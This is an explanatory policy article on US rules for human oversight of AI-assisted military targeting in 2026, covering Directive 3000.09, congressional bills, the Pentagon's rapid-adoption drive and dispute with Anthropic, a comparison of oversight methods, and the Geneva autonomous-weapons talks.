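The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

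The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal, warned that such directives can also be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by officials. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the phrase as existing policy in July. That month, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

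Some vagueness may be justified, because a 30-minute review that makes sense before striking an apartment building would take too long when defending a ship under missile attack. But a commander could also call 20 seconds "appropriate" for the apartment building, and the phrase itself gives no basis for saying he is wrong. The directive is also mainly about weapons, so it offers little guidance on how carefully a person should review targets that Maven proposes.

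Members of Congress have tried to write firmer rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Kelly's own bill goes further than most by requiring training and design features that help operators understand what a weapon is doing. Nearly all the Senate proposals Just Security compared require some human control, but none comprehensively defines it or specifies how much time and information an operator needs.

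Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill sets a more measurable standard. Before using certain AI systems, the military would have to show that their error rates were no higher than those of trained people. Maven would have failed such a test on its 2024 accuracy figures. A system that passed could still cause more mistakes in total by proposing many more targets.

### The push to adopt AI faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that AI's advantages extended to "targeting cycles, you name it", according to Good Morning America. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, requires the department to adopt frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set in law.

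On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which repeats the one-month deadline. Kane and Chaudhry write that one of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum orders standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts to be created, but it doesn't assign the assurance work to an office or direct any money to it.

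Two Pentagon offices could do the work. The operational testing office had seven days to carry out the cuts that halved its staff in 2025, and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to findings by Congress's audit office reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

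Three people would have little time for each new model. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company releases a new model every three months, that makes 32 models a year. Three people who each work 220 days a year could spend roughly 21 days on each model between them, and a full staff of ten could spend roughly 69. Those days would have to cover every use of the model, from writing memos to ranking targets.

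There is a reasonable case for speed here too, because certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a newer model has usually replaced the one under review. Kane and Chaudhry want to shorten this security check but keep a separate, independent test of whether the model works. They argue that hasty testing can even slow adoption, because operators stop using systems they have learned not to trust.

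By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for the testing sandbox, evaluation team and oversight subcommittee that Congress authorised in the previous annual defence bill. Staff who buy AI software also have trouble finding the rules on human oversight. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software-buying process. They found the controls scattered across supplementary documents, so each programme office has to interpret them for itself.

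The administration has also cut the staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm, including nearly all of Central Command's team. Kane and Chaudhry's proposed tests would measure how often a model is wrong, but a person still has to notice when it is wrong about a particular building.

### The September hearing and the Pentagon's answer

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university,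 and none representing the Pentagon.

The Pentagon generally answers this criticism by saying that AI supports decisions and people make them. Military leaders have repeatedly given this assurance, Task & Purpose reports. Retired general David Deptula similarly distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling the kill chain". Ross Coffman, another retired general, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to give AI that control, for example with weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

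Both the witnesses and the Pentagon could be right. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the US military hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. A single commander working around the clock would have had less than three minutes to approve each target, but ten working in parallel could have spent almost half an hour on each. The Pentagon has not published how many people shared the work.

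Congress doesn't seem to know either. Asked early in the Iran campaign whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. He added that he wasn't looking for that level of detail.

Officials and critics largely agree that people, not machines, must make decisions about life and death, as Vice President JD Vance said in May. In response to Vance, ARI asked Congress to require that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The Pentagon's assurance doesn't include that requirement.

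### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to use its contract terms to set limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that the law did not. Tensions over those terms grew after the Pentagon used AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then signed a contract with a competitor, OpenAI. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, records Kelly's concern about the move. Memorandum 11 later ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology.

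The government holds that it, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses lawful technology. Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving such decisions to companies is a problem. But they think the government's case is weaker as long as it can't test the systems properly itself. They also think the new rule favours suppliers who impose the fewest limits.

The contract would have done little to help the people reviewing strikes in the Iran campaign, because its limit applied to weapons that select their own targets. The campaign used Claude inside Maven, where people approved the strikes.

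### What each form of oversight costs and catches

People can oversee strikes before, during or after an attack, and each form catches different mistakes.

| Form of oversight | Delay before a strike | What it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every target | Minutes to hours | A wrong target, if the reviewer has separate evidence |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | None once the weapon is active | Attacks outside the limits |
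| Veto window | The length of the window | Visible mistakes, if somebody is free to look |
| Check on the age of intelligence | Seconds, or longer if the file is old | Changes since the last observation |
| Audit after strikes | None | Repeated mistakes, before later strikes |
| Hotline or agreed halt between states | Minutes to hours | Misread intentions |

**Approval of every target** takes the most reviewer time, because each new target needs its own review. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, suggests that operators could reduce this time by acting immediately on high-confidence identifications, reviewing medium-confidence ones and collecting more information on the rest. Suppose 1,000 identifications include 700 with high confidence, 200 with medium and 100 with low. At half an hour each, reviewing only the medium group takes 100 hours, compared with 500 for reviewing all 1,000.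 But if 2 percent of the high-confidence identifications are wrong, 14 mistaken strikes go ahead without review.

This approach therefore depends on accurate confidence scores, and the Air Force's experimental tool was overconfident. Kreps mainly wants common standards, since NATO members apply different thresholds. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is more cautious, and would require extra review of uncertain or unusual results while keeping the review of the others.

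Commanders can set limits beforehand on where an autonomous weapon may search, for how long and for what. This works well where human approval is impossible, such as when jamming cuts the link to a drone. Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for two hours and encounters 24 civilian vehicles, 12 an hour. If its operators restrict it to a quarter of the area for half an hour, and traffic is spread evenly, it encounters one or two. It then has far fewer chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target, although it is no better at telling them apart. It will also miss more enemy vehicles.

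With a **veto window**, a strike goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. Suppose ten proposals arrive together, each with a two-minute window, and an operator needs a minute to check one. The operator can check two, and the other eight strikes go ahead unchecked. If the system required approval, those eight would wait. A veto window therefore suits defence against incoming missiles much better than strikes on buildings. The House bill that Axios describes exempts missile defence, but for other weapons "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" would be enough. The word "or" could allow a veto window for strikes on buildings.

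**Checking the age of intelligence** is easy because a computer can read the date on a file. The check is aimed at the kind of mistake that killed the children in Minab, where senior officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence. A stricter version would block an old file until someone added a recent image or a named officer took responsibility for overriding the block. Central Command has tightened its own procedure since Minab. An age check would not have saved the aid worker in Kabul, whom crews had watched that same day.

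The House bill would also require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. That might have made no difference in Minab, because the outdated record was in a database that people maintained by hand.

Audits don't delay strikes, and they can stop a fault from recurring if auditors work during the campaign, but they can't help the people already killed. Kreps recommends recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence with every AI-assisted recommendation. Recording how long the reviewer spent on each one would also help.

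Auditors who examined a random 5 percent of 13,000 strikes would look at 650. If 2 percent of all the strikes were mistaken, they could expect to find 13 mistaken strikes in their sample. But if only five of the 13,000 were mistaken, they would have a 23 percent chance of finding even one, so they would also need to examine every strike reported to have killed civilians.

Hotlines and agreed halts are meant to limit escalation. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after their messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. A call between leaders still takes minutes to arrange, which is too slow to stop a clash between two swarms that react in half a second. States could agree in advance that their machines will hold fire for a fixed time after a clash, but each would worry that the other might attack during the pause. In 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi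 Jinping, agreed on a much narrower principle, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

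Before the November 2026 conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair part of the conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days a year for the next two years, with a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

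The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States wanted voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Instead of committing to a treaty, the conference on 21 November gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it is binding only when the drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

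The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

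The UN's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to people. If the experts keep that definition, even a binding agreement would set no standard for how long a person must look at a target that Maven proposes.
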